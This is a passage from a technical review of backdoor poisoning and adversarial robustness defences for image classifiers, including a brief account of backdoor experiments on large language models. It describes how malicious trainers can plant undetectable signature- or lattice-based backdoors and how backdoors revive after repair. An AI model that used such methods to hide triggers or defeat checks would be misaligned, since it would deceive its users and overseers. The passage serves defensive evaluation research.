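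An attacker can also target the certificate. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes backdoors that stop a network from certifying triggered inputs. On MNIST, the network had 97.8% accuracy and 90.8% certified robustness on ordinary images. After the defender pruned three quarters of the neurons to repair it, accuracy on triggered images was still only 63.6% and certified robustness 38.0%. An attacker could use such a backdoor to overwhelm a system that sends every uncertified input to a person, even if the system never acted on a wrong prediction.

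### When filtering and robust learning are the same problem

A-ABL treats filtering the data and then training adversarially as separate tasks. Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, under certain conditions, an algorithm that can do one can do the other. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* later restates this equivalence.

The setting has two classes, and at least one classifier in the family available to the learner labels every picture correctly. The attacker puts a trigger on pictures from one class and gives them the other label. The learner knows the set of possible triggers but not which one the attacker chose. No trigger in the set changes a picture's true class. Robust loss is the share of pictures that a classifier gets wrong under the worst trigger in the set.

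The equivalence has two directions:

- **From filtering to robustness.** Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps nearly all the clean pictures and leaves a dataset on which some classifier has a low robust loss. Then minimising the robust loss on that dataset gives a classifier that is also robust on new pictures.
- **From robustness to filtering.** Suppose at most a sixth of the data is poisoned, and a learning algorithm produces a robust classifier even when the poisoned share is twice as large. Then the defender can use that algorithm to build a good filter. The factor of two probably comes from splitting the data and using each half to check the other, since all the poison could fall in one half.

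Both directions require enough clean data and a target robust loss of at most about 10%. Current image classifiers have much higher robust losses. A-ABL's networks misclassified 53% of CIFAR-10 pictures under PGD at 8/255, even though the attacker couldn't use a visible patch. The equivalence is also statistical, so it is practical only if the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently. Manoj and Blum can guarantee this for some linear classifiers but not for deep networks.

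They also prove that adversarial training can detect a backdoor, which seems to contradict Weng and colleagues' finding that it strengthens one. The results differ because the training covers different changes to the images. Suppose the trainer considers a set of possible triggers that includes the attacker's sticker. The classifier must then learn to label every clean stop sign "stop" even with the sticker added, but the poisoned pictures show signs that look just the same and are labeled "speed limit". With enough data, no classifier of limited complexity can fit both sets of labels, so the training loss stays high, which indicates poisoning. Weng and colleagues trained with small pixel changes that could not reproduce the trigger patch, so their networks never had to fit these conflicting labels.

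In Manoj and Blum's MNIST experiment, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned pictures. They leave open how well this works in deep learning, where a large network might memorise the contradictory pictures. Clean-label poisoning creates no contradiction, so the theorem does not cover it.

Another of their results explains why backdoors are possible. They define memorisation capacity as the number of extra sets of unusual inputs to which a classifier can assign arbitrary labels while still labelling ordinary data correctly. In their setting, a backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity, measured on triggered pictures, is at least one, and must fail if it is zero. For a linear classifier whose data vary in only s of d possible directions, the capacity is at least d − s. The earlier theorem on linear triggers relies on the same unused directions. The number of poisoned pictures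 the attacker needs doesn't grow with the size of the clean dataset, so a large dataset doesn't protect a classifier by itself, and a certificate that counts changed pictures is more informative than one stated as a percentage.

### Backdoors hidden in apparently robust classifiers

A malicious trainer can do more than someone who only poisons data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

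One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If an inconspicuous part of the input, such as the lowest digits of the pixel values, contains a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Assuming secure signatures exist, someone without the key can't find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who inspects the network's weights might still notice the signature check.

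The other construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. The trainer follows the standard algorithm on the correct data but draws those weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Adding the secret pattern to an input reverses the classifier's answer.

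Suppose the training algorithm normally produces a perfectly robust classifier. A malicious trainer who can plant an undetectable backdoor can instead deliver a classifier that looks exactly the same but has an adversarial example close to every input. Both classifiers would have high robust accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. No test of the finished classifier could then certify it as robust, because the backdoored one would also pass.

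This doesn't show that an attacker who only poisons data can hide a backdoor equally well. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would leave detectable traces. They also don't show that the second construction still works if the trainer keeps adjusting all the weights by gradient descent, as trainers of deep networks normally do.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned samples, a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. The training algorithm has to learn the rule from the poisoned samples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same algorithm and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's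 success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko assumes that the defender can inspect the model and already has enough triggered inputs, perhaps from earlier incidents. In practice, these inputs are hard to obtain. The proof doesn't show how to detect a backdoor without them or how to remove one, and it excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs.

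A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that randomised smoothing makes any classifier, including one from a malicious trainer, stable against input changes well below the noise level. This is consistent with their impossibility result because smoothing replaces the delivered classifier with a new one. But a trainer who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

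A stable answer can also be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious trainer can corrupt a model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of one chosen picture. The model then gives every noisy copy of that picture the same wrong answer, so smoothing certifies that answer as stable.

A defender can avoid searching for the backdoor by querying the classifier far from the suspicious input x. If the correct answer is a linear function f, then f(x) = f(x − u) + f(u) for any u. The defender can choose u so that x − u and u each look like random ordinary inputs, on which a classifier with good average accuracy is probably right, whatever it does at x. Repeating this with different choices of u and combining the results gives a reliable answer. The guarantee extends to polynomials and to some functions of yes-or-no inputs, but it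 requires the true labels to be close to such a function, and the labels of natural photographs have no obvious structure of this kind.

### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* asks whether every classification task must permit either a backdoor that no one can remove or a defence against adversarial examples. Its main theorem adds a third possibility. For every task that a model can learn, at least one of these exists:

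- **A watermark.** The model's maker can build an accurate classifier together with a set of secret test inputs. People who receive the classifier can't tell these inputs from ordinary ones and can't answer them accurately, even if they modify the classifier. This is a backdoor used to prove ownership.
- **An adversarial defence.** The defender can build an accurate classifier that either answers an attacker's inputs with few errors or recognises that it is under attack. It must accept ordinary inputs.
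- **A transferable attack.** The attacker can produce inputs that look ordinary but fool every classifier that a defender with the same resources could build.

The proof uses a game between someone who plants a watermark and someone who tries to remove it. If the remover has a good enough strategy, the defender can reuse it against adversarial examples by comparing the remover's answers with the classifier's, since a large disagreement indicates an attack. If the remover has no such strategy, the inputs that defeat the remover serve as either a watermark or a transferable attack.

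Under the theorem, a defence that uses S units of computation is guaranteed only against attackers with somewhat less than √S units. A defender with a million units, for example, is protected against attackers with somewhat fewer than a thousand. The paper's rule of thumb is that a defender should use about the square of the number of units the attacker has. If a defence with that much computation still fails, a transferable attack may be the reason.

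More than one of these possibilities can hold for the same task. For tasks of limited complexity, measured by VC dimension, the paper constructs a defence that works against attackers with unlimited computing power. Some of these tasks also have a watermark that is secure against removers limited to a short enough running time, which makes them weak. So robustness to adversarial examples doesn't force a classifier to be vulnerable to backdoors, and Weng and colleagues' experiments are not evidence of a general law that it does.

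The paper's example of a transferable attack uses encrypted inputs, and the paper proves that any task with such an attack must contain a form of cryptographic hardness. Nobody knows whether recognising traffic signs is such a task. The theorem doesn't identify which of the three possibilities applies to a particular dataset. Its defence may refuse to answer, but the robust accuracy figures for A-ABL and PUD were all measured without that option. The theorem also concerns a model's maker who plants a backdoor, whereas with A-ABL the developer trains the network and the attacker controls only some of the pictures.

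## How joint defences are tested and whether their figures can be compared

Certificates still cover only small attacks, so the case for joint defences such as A-ABL and PUD rests mainly on experiments. On CIFAR-10, A-ABL has a robust accuracy of 47% and PUD has one of 76%, but these figures can't show which defence is more robust. Both studies also measured plain adversarial training, which reached 45.3% in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on unpoisoned data and 77.5% in those of Niu and colleagues. The same method on two similar networks shouldn't differ by 32 points, so most of that gap must come from how the researchers set up the training and the attack.

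Comparing each defence with the baseline from its own study is safer. By that measure, both are about as robust on CIFAR-10 as plain adversarial training. Even this comparison depends on the attack, because a weak attack can make a strong network and a weak one look equally robust.

### What changes a robust accuracy figure

Depending on the norm, an attack budget limits either the change to each colour value or the overall size of the change. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 per colour value allows an overall size (L2 norm) of up to 1.74, whereas researchers who limit the overall size directly often allow only 0.5. Spread evenly, a change of size 0.5 alters each value by 2.3/255, but an attacker can concentrate it on fewer values.

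The budget and the thoroughness of the search matter too. Suppose two networks each classify the same ten clean pictures correctly, and these are the smallest perturbations, in 255ths, that would fool them:

- Network A: 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15
- Network B: 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 9, 12

A thorough attack succeeds whenever a perturbation within the budget can fool the model, while a weak attack might succeed only when the budget is at least 1.25 times the size of the smallest perturbation that would work.

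| Test | Robust accuracy, network A | Robust accuracy, network B |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough attack, 4/255 | 90% | 90% |
| Thorough attack, 8/255 | 60% | 20% |
| Weak attack, 8/255 | 70% | 50% |

The difference between the networks disappears at the small budget and is halved under the weak attack. PUD's near tie with adversarial training might therefore not hold at 8/255.

A PGD attack can be weak because it takes too few steps. Zhao and Wressnegger used ten steps of 2/255, enough to move a pixel value from one edge of the perturbation budget to the other. With only two such steps, an attack starting from the clean image could change a pixel value by at most 4/255, even if the stated budget were larger.

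Niu and colleagues probably also trained their baseline against smaller perturbations than Zhao and Wressnegger did. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 4.6 points in Niu and colleagues' experiments, compared with about ten points in Zhao and Wressnegger's, and training against larger perturbations usually lowers clean accuracy more.

### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 5 and two other classes scores of 3 and 1. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all its predictions unchanged, so the network is as easy to fool as before. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the ordinary loss to zero. The gradient then gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixels, and robust accuracy appears to rise.

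AutoAttack runs four different attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size as they go. One of these replaces the ordinary loss with a ratio of differences between scores. In its basic form, the ratio is

−(score of correct class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

This gives −0.5 for the scores 5, 3 and 1, and also for 500, 300 and 100, so rescaling the network's scores doesn't stop the attack. Another attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The last tries random square-shaped changes and checks how the network's scores respond, so it needs no gradients.

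*RobustBench*, a benchmark with a public leaderboard, includes AutoAttack results for more than 120 models. Its abstract cites a large-scale study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all the original evaluations, which generally means it found lower robust accuracy.

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack figures varies too much to correct a PGD figure by subtracting a standard amount. It was less than 4 points in Tao and colleagues' experiments, but about 19 points for one network in the study of fast adversarial training.

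The leaderboard is a useful yardstick for CIFAR-10. The highest of the three leaderboard results copied in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* is 71.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255, though the full leaderboard may contain higher ones. That result comes from a much larger network than those in the A-ABL and PUD studies. PUD used a pre-activation ResNet-18, for which a better comparison is the 58.5% listed in *Initial Query*, a page on researcher Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces part of the leaderboard. The network that scored 58.5% was trained with 100 million extra synthetic images.

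Compared with these figures, 77.5% is implausibly high for plain adversarial training on a small network under the standard test. A weak attack at 8/255 could explain part of the excess, but a smaller perturbation budget or a different norm seems more likely. A-ABL's 47% is believable.

### Few triggers and few adaptive attackers

Backdoor research has no standard attack as widely accepted as those used for adversarial examples, so an attack success rate depends heavily on which triggers the researchers chose. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that most defences were tested against one to five attacks, most often BadNets and Blend. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset. The most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%.

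Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, similarly write that existing methods work only against particular triggers, at high poisoning rates, or when the defender has a large clean validation set. Anti-backdoor learning, for example, has trouble at low poisoning rates.

Abad and colleagues also ran about 2,800 successful experiments of their own, and the results varied greatly with the dataset and trigger. On CIFAR-100, neural attention distillation reduced the success of simple triggers to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%, but on ImageNet it severely damaged clean accuracy. Metasift, which selects clean data before training, was the only method that worked on ImageNet, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it stopped a clean-label attack called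 Narcissus only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits.

These experiments make it risky to extrapolate from the joint defences' results. Zhao and Wressnegger's largest dataset was Tiny-ImageNet, and Niu and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes. Neither study tested a network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

About 58% of the defences in the review had faced an adaptive attacker (67% of those from security conferences and 55% of those from AI conferences). A-ABL and PUD are among those that have not. The omission matters more for a joint defence because the attacker can choose a trigger and poisoning rate to get past the filter, and later choose a perturbation suited to the finished network. AutoAttack is no substitute for an adaptive attack, since its attacks are not designed around a particular defence's filter or repair procedure. The RobustBench team invites adaptive attacks from outside,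 partly to keep developers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack.

### Backdoors that return after repair

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took networks that five methods had repaired and trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures. The pictures carrying the trigger and the attacker's label amounted to less than 1% of the number originally poisoned, or fewer than 25 on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate.

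The backdoor came back after every repair method, including I-BAU. For two of the best methods, adversarial neuron pruning and a fine-tuning method called FST, the attack success rate recovered by about 82% and 85% on average. Networks that never had a backdoor kept a low attack success rate after the same extra training, so the few triggered pictures were not enough to teach the backdoor from scratch and must have revived something the repair had left behind.

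One repair lasted through extra training. Min and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored ResNet-18 on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. The average attack success rate was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after the extra training. Defenders can rarely use this method because it requires the exact trigger.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

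W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁.

With the lasting repair, the backdoor stayed inactive until W₀ made up more than 80% of the mixture, whereas attack success with the other repairs passed 20% once W₀ made up somewhat more than half. Those other repairs had stopped too close to the backdoored network, so a little training could reactivate the backdoor.

Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, uses reconstructed triggers and calculates each update at a point shifted towards the backdoored network:

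W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.

The backdoor is stronger at this point, so the training has more to correct and moves the repaired network further away. A larger ρ makes the repair more durable but lowers clean accuracy. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, attack success was 2.2% after repair and 4.6% after the extra training, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. The protection was weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where average attack success rose to 7.5% and the SSBA attack's success rate reached 14.3%.

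PUD seems more exposed to this problem than A-ABL because it repairs a backdoored network, whereas A-ABL trains a new one on filtered data. PUD's adversarial examples act somewhat like triggered pictures with correct labels. This resembles the repair that lasted, but BTI-DBF, one of the five methods that failed, also used approximate triggers with correct labels. A-ABL may also be vulnerable, since its filter leaves some poisoned pictures in the training data. Neither study includes a test of this kind.

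The extra training is more useful as a diagnostic than as a model of a real attack, because few attackers can change a deployed network's weights. But a developer could accidentally do the same training by updating the network with data from the same poisoned source.

### Measuring cost on a network that was never poisoned

A never-poisoned network is also the right control for clean accuracy. Researchers usually report how much a defence lowers the backdoored network's clean accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE* that this drop combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the damage the defence would do to any network. Their method trains a "twin" with the same recipe and random seed but practically no poison, then applies the same defence to it. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the "tare", after the weight of an empty container.

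Eight defences from BackdoorBench were tested on CIFAR-10 networks with a BadNets backdoor and on their twins without the backdoor. Seven of the eight lowered the twins' clean accuracy, by amounts ranging from 0.13 percentage points for fine-tuning to 5.70 for I-BAU. With I-BAU and shared adversarial unlearning, the twin lost more clean accuracy than the backdoored network did.

The eighth defence, anti-backdoor learning, ruined 41 of 50 twins in a wider set of tests. It always isolates and unlearns some pictures, even when none contain a trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger's results partly agree. On Tiny-ImageNet, the method's clean accuracy was 39.6% after training on unpoisoned data and averaged 46.4% after training on poisoned data. But after training on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was still 91.3%.

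The clean accuracy a defence is reported to lose can also depend on how well the researchers trained the network beforehand. Training normally lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates, over time. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack, the default settings never lower it, so the networks have unusually poor clean accuracy before any defence is applied. Xu and colleagues swapped the settings for WaNet and BadNets and measured the average clean accuracy lost to three fine-tuning defences, again on the twins.

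| Twin | Learning rate | Clean accuracy before defence | Cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Constant (default) | 91.5% | −1.8 points |
| WaNet | Gradually lowered | 94.2% | +0.8 points |
| BadNets | Gradually lowered (default) | 93.7% | +0.5 points |
| BadNets | Constant | 91.1% | −2.1 points |

The figures imply that all four twins ended between 93.2% and 93.4%, so the apparent gains came from finishing an incomplete training run. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two depended on such results to claim that their method did not reduce performance.

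How much a defence lowers accuracy also depends on the amount of clean data available. Fine-pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.3 points with all of it.

Subtracting the starting accuracy doesn't change the ranking of defences tested on the same backdoored network, because they all start from the same accuracy. The remaining difference between the two networks also can't be treated as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor, since poisoning may already have changed the network's accuracy before the defence was applied.

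Zhao and Wressnegger report most of what this comparison requires for A-ABL. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 83.8% with no poison and averages 82.9% over the seven attacks, so a developer whose data was never poisoned would still bear nearly all of the loss in accuracy that the defence causes. On traffic signs, it does slightly worse without poison than with it. Niu and colleagues don't clearly report PUD's effect on a network without a backdoor.

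### A trigger and a perturbation together

The usual scores test the two attacks separately, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use both on the same picture.

Suppose the correct class leads by 10 points, and the trigger and the worst perturbation within the budget each reduce that lead by 6. Either attack alone leaves the correct class 4 points ahead, so the network passes both tests. Both attacks together put the correct class 2 points behind. The voting certificate in the previous section showed the same pattern.

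Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2021), in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, showed that testing against each attack separately can miss an attack that combines them. Their compromised networks seemed robust because they generally classified pictures correctly with only the trigger or only a small perturbation. With both present, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time in most experiments. It also got past Neural Cleanse and defences based on certified robustness. Liu and colleagues repeat a warning from Weng, Lee and Wu that studying one attack at a time "may lead to a false sense of security".

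Networks can have this weakness even if nobody designed the backdoor to cause it. In a second experiment on repaired networks, Min and colleagues added perturbations of up to 16/255 to triggered pictures, without changing any weights. Attack success rose by 66 percentage points on average. The same perturbations had little effect on pictures without the trigger or on networks that had never had a backdoor, so they were not ordinary adversarial examples. Perturbations made for networks repaired with one method succeeded 32% of the time on average against networks repaired with other methods.

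The budget was twice the usual one, and these networks had no adversarial training. A joint defence that is actually robust at 8/255 might do better, but that would need testing.

A combined test would add the trigger to pictures outside the target class, run the usual adversarial attack on them, and count how many the network still classifies correctly. It needs a matching network that was never poisoned for comparison, because adversarial perturbations make any network misclassify many pictures. Suppose the unpoisoned network's robust accuracy is 47% without the trigger and 45% with it, while the defended network's falls from 47% to 12%. The backdoor then still makes the adversarial attack more effective, even if the trigger has no effect by itself.

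### A minimal protocol

Researchers should report all of a joint defence's scores for the same finished network. Otherwise, they can choose one network that resists backdoors and another that resists adversarial examples, as the language-model studies did with separate models for each task. They should also state the norm, perturbation budget and number of attack steps used to measure robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the common reference is AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

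The backdoor tests should include a patch, a whole-image trigger and a clean-label attack, at poisoning rates of about 1% and 10%. Every comparison should also include plain adversarial training, to show what the rest of the method contributes. The table lists these and the other measurements discussed above, along with what the two studies report for each.

| Measurement | A-ABL | PUD |
|---|---|---|
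| Clean accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Robust accuracy under PGD | Yes, ten steps at 8/255 | Yes, but settings not stated |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | No | No |
| Attack success rate | Seven attacks | Five attacks in the main repair tests |
| Share of triggered pictures classified correctly | No | No |
| Several poisoning rates | 1% to 20% | Not in the main repair tests |
| Plain adversarial training as a baseline | Yes, on all three scores | Clean and robust accuracy only |
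| Same defence without poison | Yes | Unclear |
| Adaptive attack | No | No |
| Attack success after brief retraining | No | No |
| Trigger and perturbation together | No | No |
| Spread over repeated runs | No | No |

Composite adversarial training lacks a more basic measurement, since Gao and colleagues didn't report its robust accuracy at all.

Several of the gaps would take little work to fill. Running AutoAttack, measuring the share of triggered pictures classified correctly, and completing the defended network's half of the combined test require only the finished network and the trigger. The retraining test adds five short epochs of training. Adaptive attacks take more work because they require designing a new trigger for each defence and training the network again to see whether the trigger survives.
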